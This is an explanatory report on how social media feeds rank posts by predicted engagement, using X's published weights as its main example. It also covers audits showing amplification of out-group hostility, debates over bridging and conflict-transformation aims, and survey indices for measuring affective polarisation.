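# Measuring social outcomes instead of engagement in recommender systems

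## What do social media feeds optimise now, and what does that miss?

A recommender system is an algorithm that chooses items from a larger pool and orders them for a user. Social media platforms use one to build the feed, the scrolling list of posts users see when they open the app. Most large platforms order that list mainly by predicted engagement, meaning behaviour they can log: clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. They do this for commercial reasons. Platforms earn the vast majority of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) points out, and people who stay and interact see more advertisements.

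Critics worry about how this arrangement affects relations between people and groups, and some researchers want to measure those effects directly. This report uses "prosocial metric" to mean any number that describes how people or groups get along, such as how much the supporters of two parties dislike each other or whether neighbours trust one another. What such a metric could add depends on what the feed already optimises.

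### From candidates to a ranked feed

X, which was Twitter until July 2023, is the best-documented current example because it publishes much of its ranking code. Documentation it released in May (X, 2026) describes how its "For You" feed works. The system first gathers recent posts by accounts the user follows, along with posts by strangers. To choose the strangers' posts, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then removes duplicates, old posts and anything by an author the user has blocked or muted. For each remaining post, another model uses what the user has liked, replied to and shared before to estimate how likely they are to take each of a set of actions.

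The May documentation lists fifteen such actions. The platform wants eleven of them, including liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and following the author. The other four are marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through, counts about sixty predictions in the fuller code that X released in August.

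Next comes the value model, the formula that combines the predictions about an item into the one score that decides its rank. X uses a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

X left the weights out of its May release but published them in August. Social Media Today reported the main ones, based on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code.

| Predicted action by the viewer | Weight, August 2026 |
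|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | about 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | about 5 |
| Following the author | about 4 |
| Reposting | about 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

In an invented example, a viewer has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking a second post and a 3% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 0.5 for likes and 5 for replies, and leaving other actions aside, the first post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.17. The second post ranks higher, although the viewer is less likely to like it, because they are more likely to reply, and the score is the same whether that reply is a thank-you or an insult.

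The weights multiply probabilities, not counts. A report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5, so a claim went around that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR explains that it doesn't, because the system multiplies −234 by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post. That chance is usually tiny, so the weight has to be large to make any difference.

After computing the sum, the system makes a few adjustments. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. The system then sorts the candidates, selects 50 and shows 35.

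The exact weights are less reliable than the form of the formula. Platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warned after the first release in 2023. By early December 2026, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72, according to one user's reading of the latest code (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). The published code is also incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, worked backwards through X's 2025 release from the visible timeline and found 13 points where the code depended on a model, list or setting that X had not published. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a platform runs the code it discloses.

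### Engagement and its externalities

Every term in X's sum concerns one user and one post. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. Factory smoke is the textbook example, because neither the factory nor its customers pay for the harm to the neighbours.

Suppose a post mocks immigrants, and the feed shows it to people who already dislike immigrants. They like it, reply to it and copy the link, and hardly any of them report it, so it scores well. The post harms immigrants and erodes whatever goodwill they had with the people around them, but they may never see it, so their reactions don't affect its score. The heavy penalties for reports and blocks do little about this, since they depend on what each viewer is likely to do. The score also misses benefits. If someone reads a fair account of a rival group's grievance and is a bit less bitter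 at work the next day, the system records only the reading time, worth 0.004 points per second.

Choosing better weights might not fix this. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the 2023 version of X's algorithm and ran it on posts from the 2024 US election. Swapping in the weights that X published in 2026 left the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sources statistically unchanged. The study was about misinformation, but in any weighted sum one kind of engagement can stand in for another, so plenty of likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies.

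Li and Gao had more success with a different formula, which marked a post down unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes. At its stricter settings, it cut the share of exposure going to low-credibility sources by about 8%. It did not push down posts whose individual claims were misleading because, according to Li and Gao, predictions of engagement carry little information about whether a claim is true. They probably also carry little information about whether two groups are getting on better. If so, changing the formula won't help, and a platform that cares about relations between groups has to measure something else.

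A second difficulty is that Li and Gao count replies as a sign of thought. Facebook made a similar assumption when it announced, in a post titled "Bringing People Closer Together", that its ranking would favour "deeper" engagement such as comments and reactions. In 2021, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* reported that posts about the political out-group (the party one does not support) were especially likely to draw comments and reactions, above all the angry reaction. Facebook's change may therefore have rewarded posts attacking the other side.

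### Signals, metrics and what makes them good

A signal is a number used to rank a single item, such as the probability that a post will get a reply. A metric is a number used to judge a whole system, over time or in an experiment, such as average time spent per day or average dislike between two parties' supporters. Hostility between groups is naturally a metric because it isn't a property of any single post. To reduce it, a platform can compare two versions of its ranking and keep the one with the better result. It can also find a signal that seems related, such as a classifier's estimate of whether a post attacks a group, and rank by that in the hope that the metric improves.

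Metrics of relations between groups measure either a state or a change. Suppose researchers use a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks for warmth towards a group on a scale from 0 to 100, and supporters of one party give the other 25 degrees in January and 27 in June. Each reading measures a state, and the two-degree rise is a change. A state metric shows how bad relations are, but much of any reading comes from history and party politics rather than the platform. A change is closer to what a platform might influence. Still, the rise could be due to the end of an election, and isolating the feed's effect would require a comparison with similar people who kept their old feed. Changes are also noisier. If both readings have independent errors of the same size, the typical error in the difference is about 1.4 times as large as in either reading.

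Polarisation should also be divided into two kinds. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' policy positions, and affective polarisation is dislike of the other group relative to one's own. Someone who rates their own party at 75 degrees on a feeling thermometer and the other party at 25 has an affective gap of 50. People who agree on most policies may still detest each other, so affective polarisation can be high when ideological polarisation is low.

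A metric is valid if it measures what it is said to measure, and reliable if it gives similar values in similar conditions. Facebook can count comments with almost no error, so the count is very reliable, but it has poor validity as a measure of closeness between people. A well-worded survey question put to forty people could be valid but unreliable because the sample is so small.

Finally, studies ask their questions on different scales, and to compare them researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of answers:

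effect in SD = (average with the changed feed − average with the comparison feed) ÷ SD of the answers

If thermometer answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 20 degrees, a rise of two degrees is an effect of 0.1 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 SD would move the average answer from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 59th. Whether that is large depends on what is being measured and how many people it affects.

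### An audit of Twitter's ranking

The most useful evidence that a real feed leaned towards hostility comes from an audit by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants answered questions about all of the tweets, mixed at random. The design controls for whom people follow, which most earlier work on engagement and anger had failed to do.

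Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement ranking selected tweets with a stronger partisan lean and more animosity towards a political out-group (both 0.24 SD). The tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets). After reading these tweets, participants said they felt worse about their political out-group (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their in-group (0.08 SD).

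An earlier version of the article, also called *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, reports that 46% of the political tweets in the engagement feed contained out-group animosity, against 38% in the chronological one. Such animosity was already common in the chronological feed, and ranking raised its share by eight percentage points. The engagement feed also held more tweets from the reader's out-group, 16% of political tweets against 11%, which does not fit the idea that the algorithm cuts people off from the other side.

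For each tweet, participants in the audit said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. These answers are stated preferences, as opposed to preferences a platform infers from behaviour. Overall, participants wanted the engagement feed's tweets only slightly more than the chronological feed's (0.06 SD). They wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's (−0.18 SD), even though Twitter's own tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

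In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Animosity towards the reader's out-group stayed about the same, and tweets by the out-group became rarer. This is what we would expect from the externality argument, because people asked about their own feed remove what bothers them, and attacks on others bother them less.

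The researchers also tried a small change to the rule, breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those that did not express out-group animosity. Hostile content fell considerably, and the feed no longer tilted towards the reader's own side. The pool held only twenty tweets, half of them already picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get different results. Still, measuring hostility separately improved the feed in a way that users' preferences alone had not.

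The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the platform has since replaced its ranking model. Later studies of X point in a similar direction, but their results differ by political leaning. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports on 1,120 synthetic accounts run on X during the 2024 presidential election. The "For You" feed showed left-leaning accounts 80% more toxic content than the feed of followed accounts did, but there was no significant difference for right-leaning accounts. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covered in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), found more enraging content in Democrats' feeds, for reasons that remain unclear.

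None of this shows that engagement ranking has a lasting effect on what people think of each other. Milli and colleagues asked participants how they felt about the out-group straight after each tweet, so they measured self-reported changes over a few seconds. Someone could answer "worse" after ten tweets and still give the out-group their usual rating on a feeling thermometer the following week. When researchers switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 US election, they found no significant effect on affective polarisation over periods of up to three months.

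Milli and colleagues point out a limitation of that experiment. It changed the feeds of some users while everyone else, including the people writing the posts, kept the old ranking. If politicians, journalists and ordinary users learn from engagement ranking that attacks get attention, their more hostile posts will also appear in chronological feeds, and comparing the two feeds will understate how much hostility the ranking causes.

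## Is less polarisation the right aim?

A platform that wants to improve relations between groups has to decide what counts as an improvement. The choice is no longer only theoretical, since *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several alternative rankings on 9,386 people over six months. The paper calls such rankings "prosocial", a word that covers cooperation, empathy and mutual aid, which are different aims.

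### What each aim would reward

When a protest movement against police violence faces opponents who back the police, a platform could pursue at least five aims. For each one, the platform could measure success while something important goes wrong.

| Aim | What the feed would favour | How it could succeed and still disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Less disagreement | Posts that bring the two sides' views on policing closer | The protesters give up their demands |
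| Less hostility | Posts that make each side dislike the other less | The feed hides the subject and everyone watches pet videos |
| More mutual understanding | Posts that explain accurately why the other side thinks as it does | Each side understands the other and likes it no better |
| More cooperation | Posts about joint work, such as a public meeting on body cameras | The sides cooperate on small matters and avoid the main grievance |
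| Less support for violence | Posts that discourage attacks on people and property | Both sides stay peaceful and go on despising each other |

Suppose an organiser writes that the police chief is a liar who protects killers, and tells marchers to stay peaceful whatever happens. The post might well increase hostility towards the police and reduce support for violence. A feed would then rank the post lower if it aimed to reduce hostility, but higher if it aimed to reduce violence.

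In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a Stanford experiment that tested ways to improve Americans' political attitudes, one intervention reduced animosity between partisans but increased support for partisan violence. Researchers also dispute whether people who dislike the other party are more willing to accept anti-democratic behaviour. A platform therefore can't assume that reducing animosity will also reduce support for violence or anti-democratic behaviour.

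### Making conflict constructive

In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) proposes that feeds aim for conflict transformation rather than the removal of disagreement. The idea comes from professional peacebuilders, who help divided societies settle their differences without violence. It treats conflict as a normal part of how societies change and tries to alter how people conduct it, whereas conflict resolution tries to end it. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Stray gave democracy as an example, since people vote instead of fighting.

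Stray and two co-authors explain the reasoning more fully in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*. They start from the psychologist Morton Deutsch's 1969 observation that destructive conflicts tend to grow beyond their original cause and continue after people have forgotten it. Each side turns from persuasion to threats, expects more uniform opinions from its members and lets its militants take over from its conciliators. All this happens long before anyone is hurt, so a platform that waits for violence will act too late.

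Disagreement about policy need not start this spiral. Dislike of the other side is more dangerous, because it can turn an argument about police budgets into one about what sort of people the other side are. Stray and his co-authors therefore suggest this dislike, called affective polarisation, as a reasonable first thing to measure. They think platforms are unfit to judge which side is right and should not have the power to do so. They also oppose suppressing all conflict, which they regard as authoritarian. In the policing example, the feed would still show demands to cut the budget and the evidence behind them, but it would stop promoting posts that treat every protester or every police supporter as an enemy.

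Bridging is a closely related goal: to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue, deliberate or cooperate productively. Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who has developed the idea with the researcher Luke Thorburn, made an early case for it in the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). He argues that if engagement ranking helps divisive politicians and journalists succeed, a ranking that rewarded posts well received on both sides would have the opposite effect.

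Showing people more posts from the other side counts as bridging only if it increases understanding or trust, and hostile contact can reduce both. Bridging doesn't require agreement. A police supporter might come to see why the protesters are afraid and still vote against every reform they propose.

Both goals are better aims for a feed than "less polarisation" because they leave room for disagreement. The objections below are mostly about what happens when a company turns either goal into a metric.

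### Inequality and the status quo

Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that polarisation may be a necessary result of efforts to achieve democracy. Political identities roughly follow social groups, and social groups have unequal power. When a group with less power demands equality, it threatens the dominant group's status. The dominant group reacts, and the two move further apart. Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police violence and racism, began in 2013 and provoked a strong backlash, including a wave of flags in support of the police, so the country got worse if polarisation is the only measure. Kreiss and McGregor also point out that the less polarised past many scholars use for comparison coincided with white authoritarian rule in the American South, which both parties generally upheld.

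One criticism of feeling thermometers, which ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards a group, is that they ignore the reasons for the feeling. They treat a racial justice activist's dislike of white supremacists the same way as the white supremacists' dislike of the activist. If a feed's only aim is to raise these ratings, police reform and protesters going quiet count as equal successes, and the second may be much easier to bring about. Ranking emotional or moralising posts lower could also take away a movement's main means of getting attention.

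When Hendrix raised a similar criticism, Stray largely accepted it. He answered that a society needs a "just peace", a concept from the study of how wars end, because the fighting will return if the underlying injustice remains. He added that a bit less than half of Americans have different concerns, and that progress towards justice will be harder if nobody can talk to them.

This answer works well for peacebuilding but is less convincing for feeds. Peacebuilders can press for changes to courts, policing or land ownership. A recommender system can only reorder posts, and its value model wouldn't measure whether the injustice had ended. Kreiss and McGregor instead want platforms to put democracy ahead of social cohesion and to treat movements for equality differently from anti-democratic ones. They think the difference is clear between Black Lives Matter and "Stop the Steal", the campaign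 to overturn the 2020 election result. But in many other conflicts the platform would have to decide which movement is the democratic one, and Stray and his co-authors don't trust it to make that decision.

Part of the problem may have a technical remedy. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines whether ranking by diverse approval, meaning approval from people who usually disagree, leaves some users with nothing they support. The researchers used comments about campus protests from two online sessions of about 300 people each, and selected eight comments per question. When they selected the comments with the most approval across left, centre and right, 15% of users approved of none of the eight. When they selected those with the most approval overall, which they treat as engagement ranking, the figure was 18%. This suggests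 that the usual approach does not serve people outside the mainstream any better.

They then added a rule called justified representation, borrowed from the theory of elections. With *n* users and *k* places for comments, the rule requires that in every group of at least *n*/*k* users who all approve of the same comment, at least one member approves of a selected comment. With 300 users and eight places, *n*/*k* is 37.5, so the rule applies to groups of 38 or more. It cut the share of users who approved of none of the selected comments to 4% under diverse approval and 5% under engagement. The diverse-approval score fell by only about 6% on average.

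The rule needs no labels for race or party, so it can represent groups the platform never thought of. But it doesn't guarantee representation to a group of 30, and it can count a group as represented when only one member approves. Making a comment about an injustice visible also doesn't remedy the injustice. Revel and colleagues used old comments and approvals partly inferred by a model, so they don't know how users would react to such a ranking.

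### Agonism and the limits of metrics

Another objection comes from agonism, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's account of democracy. Marijn Sax's *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) explains it and applies it to news recommenders. Mouffe holds that some political choices, such as how far to trade liberty against equality, have no rational solution. A society can settle them only by favouring one side. If it then describes the settlement as a consensus, it hides that somebody lost and makes the losers look unreasonable when they object. Insisting on calm, reasoned speech can have the same effect, because people with a grievance are often angry.

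Mouffe wants to turn enemies, who deny each other's right to take part in politics, into adversaries, who fight hard but accept that right. This is close to conflict transformation, and Stray and his co-authors cite her in support of it. They can therefore agree with the agonistic objection in principle and still defend conflict transformation.

Deliberative and agonistic views of democracy may conflict once someone has to choose a metric. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) sets out how a news organisation might derive its metrics from a model of democracy. Under a deliberative model, which values reasoned debate, the recommender should show less emotional and provocative material (low "activation") and represent viewpoints equally. Under a critical model, which is roughly agonistic, it should raise activation and give extra room to marginalised voices. An angry post from a protest would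 lower a feed's score under the deliberative model and raise it under the critical one. A platform that ranks by civility is therefore taking a position on what democracy is for, even if it doesn't mean to.

Sax doesn't think that simply increasing provocation would work either. Too much could make people see their opponents as enemies again, and nobody can reliably predict how much a given reader will tolerate.

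Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, doubts that any closed metric, a fixed quantity to maximise, can capture democratic health. He criticises Ovadya's proposal. Clyde argues that when a small representative group of citizens meets to discuss an issue, the value is that members leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection. A feed that predicts which posts will bridge a divide skips that process. Basic rights are also hard to express as something to optimise, because warmer feelings among other people don't make up for one person's loss of rights. And if an algorithm is optimised strongly enough to reduce division, the easiest way to do so may be to bury one of the opposing views. Clyde asks whether climate campaigners, for example, should soften their warnings to score better.

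Supporters of bridging concede much of this. They recommend using several metrics together and judging all of them against the goal as stated in words. They reply that engagement is itself a narrow metric, and that platforms adopted it with far less scrutiny. Both points are fair, but several metrics still need weights. If a change to the feed lowers animosity and raises support for violence, as in the Stanford project, someone has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, which can't be determined from the data. Clyde's argument is much stronger against a platform that maximises one number than against one that keeps its existing ranking and checks for a rise in hostility before launching a new feature, although even a check invites some gaming.

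### Which divides, and by what right?

Some divides hardly need bridging. Revel and colleagues imagine a platform for fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks, where the only posts both groups like are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both. A bridging feed would fill up with posts about him, and the fans would lose the rivalry they came for.

In other cases, bridging can do harm. Left and right may share a prejudice against a small minority, and a post expressing it would then win approval on both sides. Some groups also aim to deny others their rights, and many people would object to any attempt to increase trust in such groups. Supporters of bridging answer that a platform should add constraints and choose carefully which divides to bridge. That is sensible, but it requires the platform to judge who is right, which conflict transformation was supposed to let it avoid.

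Aiming for less polarisation also raises the question of what gives a company the right to shape attitudes at all. Hendrix raised with Stray the complaint that Stray wanted an "algorithmic nanny state". Stray replied that freedom of expression matters but has to be balanced against other values, that education and public health also try to influence people, and that no ranking is neutral. A feed will affect relations between groups even if its designers don't specify how it should.

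The last point is strong, but the comparison with schools and health agencies supports the critics as much as Stray. Those bodies usually answer to a government that voters can remove, while Facebook's users have no such power over Facebook. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) criticises measures such as bridging for leaving control with centralised platforms that watch their users closely. A tool that can lower hostility could presumably also raise it if the platform's owner changed or a government applied pressure.

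### Who should choose the aim?

At present, companies choose the aim. Stray told Hendrix that a small number of executives and engineers should not make these decisions, and he and his co-authors call for public guidelines on designing platforms for societies in conflict. *Recommenders with a mission* leaves the choice to a media company's editorial team, which makes sense for a newspaper that readers pick partly for its outlook. This suits a general platform less well, because its users include both the protesters and their opponents.

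Regulators have a better claim to speak for the public, at least in a democracy, but governments are often parties to the conflict. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* describes how military groups in Myanmar used Facebook to incite violence and later restricted it to hold back opposition to their coup. A government that could define "divisive" could use that power against the protest in our example. Public guidelines that limit what a platform may reward seem safer than letting a ministry set the target.

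*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting users choose for themselves, either by instructing their feed in ordinary language or by picking from a set of audited ranking algorithms. This respects individual freedom but does little about harm to third parties. In the Twitter audit, ranking by users' stated preferences mostly removed attacks on the users' own side. Ovadya similarly argues that, without bridging, schemes that let people choose their own ranking still reward those who divide.

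Cheng and colleagues also propose collective choices, including feeds that communities design around shared values and a daily ballot in which users vote on temporary priorities, such as more local news. A ballot is easy to understand, but the larger side could win it every day. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes that citizens and communities pay subscriptions to increase the weight of content they value, especially content that bridges their internal divisions or represents them fairly. Poorer communities would get subsidies, since otherwise a well-funded police association could outbid the protesters, but someone would have to decide which communities qualify.

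Ovadya would ask the people affected by feeds what those feeds should reward, with bridging as the default. One way to do this is to choose a representative panel by lottery and give it time to hear evidence. Ireland has used such a panel on abortion and France on climate policy, so ordinary citizens can handle contested questions, although neither panel dealt with a feed. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes something more modest, that a representative sample of the public score news stories for civic value and that the scores help rank them. Both ideas are still only proposals. Cheng and colleagues write that, beyond small experiments, nobody has seriously tried to design social media for democratic discourse.

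A panel looks like the most defensible choice for a large platform, mainly because its members could weigh hostility against other concerns, such as violence or free expression, and explain their reasons in public. But it would not answer Kreiss and McGregor's objection. A panel that mirrors the country will have few members from a small minority, and the rest may prefer a quiet feed. The minority would need some guarantee that could not be removed by the panel's vote, such as a representation rule with a threshold low enough to protect it.

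## How do surveys measure hostility between groups?

The most direct way to find out whether a feed affects hostility between groups is to ask people how they feel about the other side. Political scientists have a small set of standard questions for this.

### The questions

The experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* used most of these questions, all taken from earlier research. Its participants were American, so "the other party" means Republicans to a Democrat and Democrats to a Republican.

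| What it measures | What the survey asks | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth (the feeling thermometer) | "Please indicate how you feel toward" members of the other party, and of one's own | 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral |
| Comfort with friendship | "How comfortable are you having friends who are" members of the other party, and of one's own | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
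| Intergroup empathy | Whether one finds it "difficult to see things from" the other party's point of view, and whether it is important to try | Seven steps from strong disagreement to strong agreement |
| Support for partisan violence | Whether one's own party is justified in using violence for its goals "these days", and when it may send threatening messages to the other party's leaders | 0 to 100 |
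| Beliefs about the other side's support for violence | How an average member of the other party would answer the same two questions about their own side | Five options from "at no time" to "all of the time" |

Agreeing that it is difficult to see the other party's point of view suggests low empathy, while agreeing that it is important to try suggests high empathy, so researchers have to reverse the scoring of one statement before combining them. Someone can also agree with both statements because they value trying to see the other party's point of view but struggle to do it.

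Most people answer the violence questions close to zero, so the average has little room to fall and careless answers can noticeably inflate it. If 3% of respondents click at random and their answers average 50, they add 1.5 points to the overall average.

The last row measures fear more than dislike. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, people tend to think the other side sees them as more extreme and less human than it does. A feed could correct this belief without making anyone feel warmer toward the other side. To tell whether a belief is mistaken or just pessimistic, researchers need to compare it with what the other side says about itself. Both questions need the same answer scale for this comparison, but the published versions use different scales.

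### When a smaller gap misleads

A person who gives their own party 80 on the thermometer and the other party 25 has an affective gap of 55. If their own party has a bad month and they lower its rating to 78, the gap shrinks to 53, although they like the other party no better. The gap would also shrink to 53 if they instead raised the other party's rating to 27, which is presumably the change a platform would want. Feed experiments tend to find changes of about this size, so it matters which rating changed.

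For this reason, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), which tested conversations with a chatbot, used warmth towards the other party as its main measure. That warmth rose by 4.3 points, while warmth towards people's own party fell by about one point. Because the study reports both changes, readers can check that the gap shrank mostly through greater warmth towards the other party rather than less warmth towards their own. Grünewald, Buntfuß and Leininger, in *Love, Loathing or Both*, go further and argue that the two feelings are distinct concepts that researchers should not merge.

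Another option is to keep only the lower of the two ratings, as *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) does. In the example above, the lower rating is 25 both before and after the bad month, so the score doesn't change.

Some people give high numbers to everyone and others give low ones. Using the gap between a person's two ratings has the advantage of removing the effect of this habit. For example, someone who answers 60 and 5 has the same gap, 55, as someone who answers 80 and 25. It is sensible to publish both ratings alongside the gap.

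### Building the index

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge combined the thermometer with the friendship question. One runs from 0 to 100 and the other from 1 to 7, so the researchers first standardised each answer:

z = (answer − average answer) ÷ SD of the answers

They then subtracted the other party's score from the own party's score, once for each type of question, and averaged the two differences:

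index = ½ × [(z own − z other, thermometer) + (z own − z other, friends)]

Suppose people rate their own party 75 degrees on average (SD 20) and the other party 30 (SD 25). Our respondent's ratings of 80 and 25 standardize to 0.25 and −0.20, a difference of 0.45. Suppose also that answers on friendship average 6 for one's own party (SD 1) and 4.5 for the other (SD 1.5). The respondent's answers of 6 and 3 standardize to 0 and −1, a difference of 1. The index is the average of the two differences, (0.45 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 0.73.

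A score of zero on this index means average hostility for the sample, which may be high. Like the simple gap, the index also falls when respondents feel less warmly towards their own party, even if they are no less hostile towards the other party. If the respondent's warmth towards their own party falls to 78, the index drops to about 0.68.

The researchers preregistered the index, meaning that they published their plan before the experiment so that they could not pick a flattering measure afterwards. But the registry entry by Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, says only that the team will standardise the four answers and "add them up", which, taken literally, would measure how warm people are towards everybody. The later paper describes the subtraction, which is the usual practice, and acknowledges that the plan had not specified it precisely. The registry also lists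 a 101-point scale for the friendship question, while the paper lists a seven-point scale.

### Countries with many parties

Subtracting a person's rating of the opposing party from their rating of their own party is harder in a country like the Netherlands, which had thirteen parties in parliament during a survey in 2020 and 2021. A Dutch voter may like three of them and detest two. *Affective polarization in Europe* describes two solutions. Researchers can compare a person's rating of their favourite party with their ratings of all the others, or measure how widely the person's ratings spread.

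Wagner (2020), in *Affective polarization in multiparty systems*, proposed weighting the ratings by each party's share of the vote, so that dislike of a large rival counts for more than dislike of a fringe party. Kasper, Schumacher and Bakker (2025), in *Assessing Affective Polarization*, give the formula for the weighted spread in two steps:

average liking = Σ (vote share × rating)

weighted spread = √[Σ vote share × (rating − average liking)²]

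If a voter rates three parties 8, 3 and 1 out of 10, and those parties won 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote, the voter's average rating weighted by vote share is 4 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 5.1. The weighted spread (standard deviation) around that average is about 3.0. With two parties of equal size, the spread is half the gap between the ratings, so ratings of 80 and 25 out of 100 give 27.5. A voter who hates every party equally scores zero, as does one who likes them all equally.

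Wagner applied measures of this kind to surveys from 51 countries and found that the exact formula made little difference. The United States scored lower than most of the others, including Sweden and Ireland. But the difference between people who identify with a party and people who don't was larger in the United States than in any of the other countries.

Rating thirteen parties is tedious, and bored respondents give worse answers. Kasper and colleagues therefore calculated the score for thousands of smaller sets of Dutch parties and compared each with the score from all thirteen. Sets of five correlated at 0.70 on average with the full measure, but individual sets ranged from 0.36 to 0.95. The best sets contained large parties from across the political spectrum. Across 39 countries, three to five well-chosen parties were usually enough.

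Many of these surveys ask how people feel about parties rather than about the people who vote for them. *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization across Countries?* (Tichelbaecker, Gidron and colleagues) found that the two feelings are related in ten countries, though more closely in some than in others. Someone can despise a party's leaders and get on well with a neighbour who votes for it. Asking about voters is therefore better for evaluating a feed that is supposed to improve relations between people.

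### Ethnic and religious divides

A thermometer question can be used with any pair of groups. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* asked participants how warmly they felt towards people who agree with a policy statement and people who disagree with it. This wording suits disagreements that don't follow party lines. For a religious divide, a survey could name Catholics and Protestants instead.

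People may be less honest about disliking an ethnic or religious group than about disliking a rival political party. Iyengar and Westwood, two political scientists who compared partisan with racial hostility in the United States, argue that Americans openly show dislike of the other party because there are no norms against it. Most societies have at least some norms against insulting an ethnic or religious group, so people who rate a minority at 40 could be more hostile than people who give a rival party the same rating. Iyengar and Westwood also observed behaviour and used implicit tests, which try to detect attitudes people don't state. Respondents must also say which group they belong to, which can be dangerous in a violent conflict.

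Wagner's weights also understate hostility toward small groups. Imagine a country where everyone in the majority rates the majority at 80 and a minority at 0. If the groups are equally large, the weighted spread is 40. If the minority is 2% of the population, the spread is only about 11, although the hatred is just as strong and the minority is probably in more danger. Giving large parties more weight makes sense because they may win power, but that reasoning doesn't apply to people who need protection. A better approach would be to report each pair of groups separately and recruit extra members of small groups, since an ordinary sample of 1,000 would include only about twenty people from a 2% minority.

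### Does the thermometer track behaviour?

Economic games offer one way to check whether thermometer readings are connected with how people treat each other. *Tribalism in America* reports on an online survey of 1,210 Americans in May 2019 that included three such games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much money to give someone else. In the trust game, a player sends money to another in the hope of getting some back, and in the public goods game, players contribute to a shared pot. Supporters of a party were more generous to fellow supporters and trusted them more. *Tribalism in America* compares this pattern to the ethnic divisions its researchers had seen in societies with violent conflicts. Iyengar and Westwood also found that partisans discriminated against the other party, and that they did so more than people discriminated by race.

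So the hostility that surveys measure also shows up in behaviour. But this doesn't show that a person who moves from 25 to 27 degrees will treat anyone differently, which a platform making small changes to a feed would need to know.

Disliking a group and avoiding it are also partly separate. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* compared questions about dislike with questions about keeping one's distance among 2,174 people in Belgium and the Netherlands. The measures overlapped but had somewhat different causes, and their links to supposed consequences varied a lot. This is a good reason to ask about friends as well as warmth, and perhaps to report the two separately.

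The thermometer also doesn't measure how intense a feeling is. A rating of 25 could come from someone who is furious with the other party or from someone who finds it vaguely unpleasant. *Beyond Valence*, which surveyed about 1,000 people in each of the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, found that thermometers measure liking and disliking but not emotional arousal. Arousal was often more closely related to political engagement and attitudes to democracy than thermometer ratings were.

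### Does hostility weaken support for democracy?

Much of the concern about affective polarisation comes from the idea that people who hate their opponents will tolerate cheating to keep them out of power. People who dislike the other party more tend to support democratic norms less, but a third factor, such as a threatening news story or an authoritarian outlook, could produce both attitudes. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* describes some scholars who expect dire consequences, others who doubt there is any effect, and a cautious group in between.

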